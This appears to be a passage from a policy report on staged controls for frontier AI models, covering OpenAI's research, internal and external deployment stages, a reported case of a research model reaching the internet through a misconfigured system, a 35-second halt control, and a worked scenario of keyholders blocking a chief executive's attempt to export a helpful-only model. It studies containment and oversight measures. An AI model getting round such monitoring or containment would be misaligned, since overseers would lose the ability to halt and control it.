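Reviewers can do much of the judging before any request arrives. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

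During research, the model stays in an environment without internet access, and OpenAI monitors all its activity. Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Public release involves more testing, including by outsiders for the most capable models.

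OpenAI can still reverse the first of these steps. On 20 September a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured system. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the work for about two and a half hours. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such a control would not work on a copy on someone else's machines, so a review that permits such a copy should be stricter than a review for staff use.

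The stages concern who uses a model and under what safeguards. If a company also recorded where each version's weights could go, a procedural keyholder could look up a decision that specialists had already made without time pressure. For example, a helpful-only version might be cleared only for research on the company's own servers. A request to send it to a customer would then fail a simple check, unless reviewers had approved that use in advance.

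Such an arrangement depends on who controls the reviews. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), but leadership can approve or reject its recommendations (*Preparedness Framework v2*). A chief executive who wanted to clear a helpful-only model for export might therefore overrule the reviewers months before any keyholder saw a request. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes instead that Congress give an expert board binding power over major decisions in a government project.

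Outsiders could help if they have enough access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

The evidence reviewers should expect is also unsettled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. Staged safeguards also add expense and delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's August safety changes at 20% during development and predicts longer waits between releases.

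### The Friday request, hour by hour

Suppose the company in the running example combines these arrangements. An outside custodian's software sorts requests, and four of five judging keyholders must consent to a sensitive one, so two refusals block it. Any one keyholder can also impose a 72-hour hold. Routine requests need only procedural checks, though a keyholder can still refuse one that is plainly illegitimate. Customer contracts allow time for a hold and name an official who can answer questions.

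- **6:00 p.m.** The chief executive files the request. It passes all six formal checks, but the software sends it to the panel because a full copy of a helpful-only model would leave the secure environment. The same-day change to the list of approved destinations is also a trigger.
- **6:05 p.m.** The custodian alerts the five keyholders and an independent director.
- **6:30 p.m.** The keyholders divide the work. One calls the agency, one calls the data centre's operator and one speaks to the colleagues who countersigned. The fourth looks up the model's clearance, while the fifth asks the chief executive who set the deadline.
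- **8:30 p.m.** Each keyholder records a provisional decision, and then they share what they found. The model has clearance for internal research only. The chief executive's office chose the deadline.
- **9:00 p.m.** The official at the agency has not called back. One keyholder imposes the hold and gives the reasons in writing. The company offers the agency supervised access on its own servers over the weekend.
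- **11:00 p.m.** The chief executive tells an engineer to copy the model from a running server. The engineer can see the hold in the custodian's log and calls the director, who has known about the request for five hours.

The director still has to persuade the board to act, and a loyal engineer might make the copy without calling anyone.

On Monday the official might confirm that the agency needs a full copy and will accept monitoring. The specialists would then review the model for that use, and the panel could consent with a delay of a few days. If the contract provides only for supervised access, the keyholders should refuse to release a copy, and the agency already has the access it needs. If the official and a second office at the agency were both part of the chief executive's plan, the panel would probably consent.

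The table compares this design with simpler ones, using the earlier figures of 1,000 requests a year and five keyholders. The two panels that exercise judgment each need consent from four keyholders.

| Arrangement | What it would catch | What it would miss | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural checks only | Forged, incomplete or unauthorised requests | A false purpose in a complete file, or a rule that leaders changed first | 250 hours at three minutes per file, or software |
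| Judgment on every request | 91% of bad requests in the model | Lies that outside sources support | 20,000 hours, with about four legitimate requests blocked |
| Delay and notice only | Hurried attempts, if a board or regulator acts in time | Patient requesters, and leaders whose board supports them | Up to three days' delay on each of 50 sensitive requests |
| Combined design | 73% of bad requests if one in five passes as routine, and 91% if none does | Split or mislabelled requests, and lies that outside sources support | About 1,000 hours, one legitimate request blocked every five years, and some three-day holds |

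Like the earlier model, these percentages assume that keyholders make mistakes independently. They also assume that people who judge 1,000 requests a year stay as alert as people who judge 50. This makes judging every request look better than it should, since keyholders with that workload would probably start to skim. The combined design's figure depends more on how well requests are sorted, so the company should have outsiders test the sorting before it relies on the routine track.
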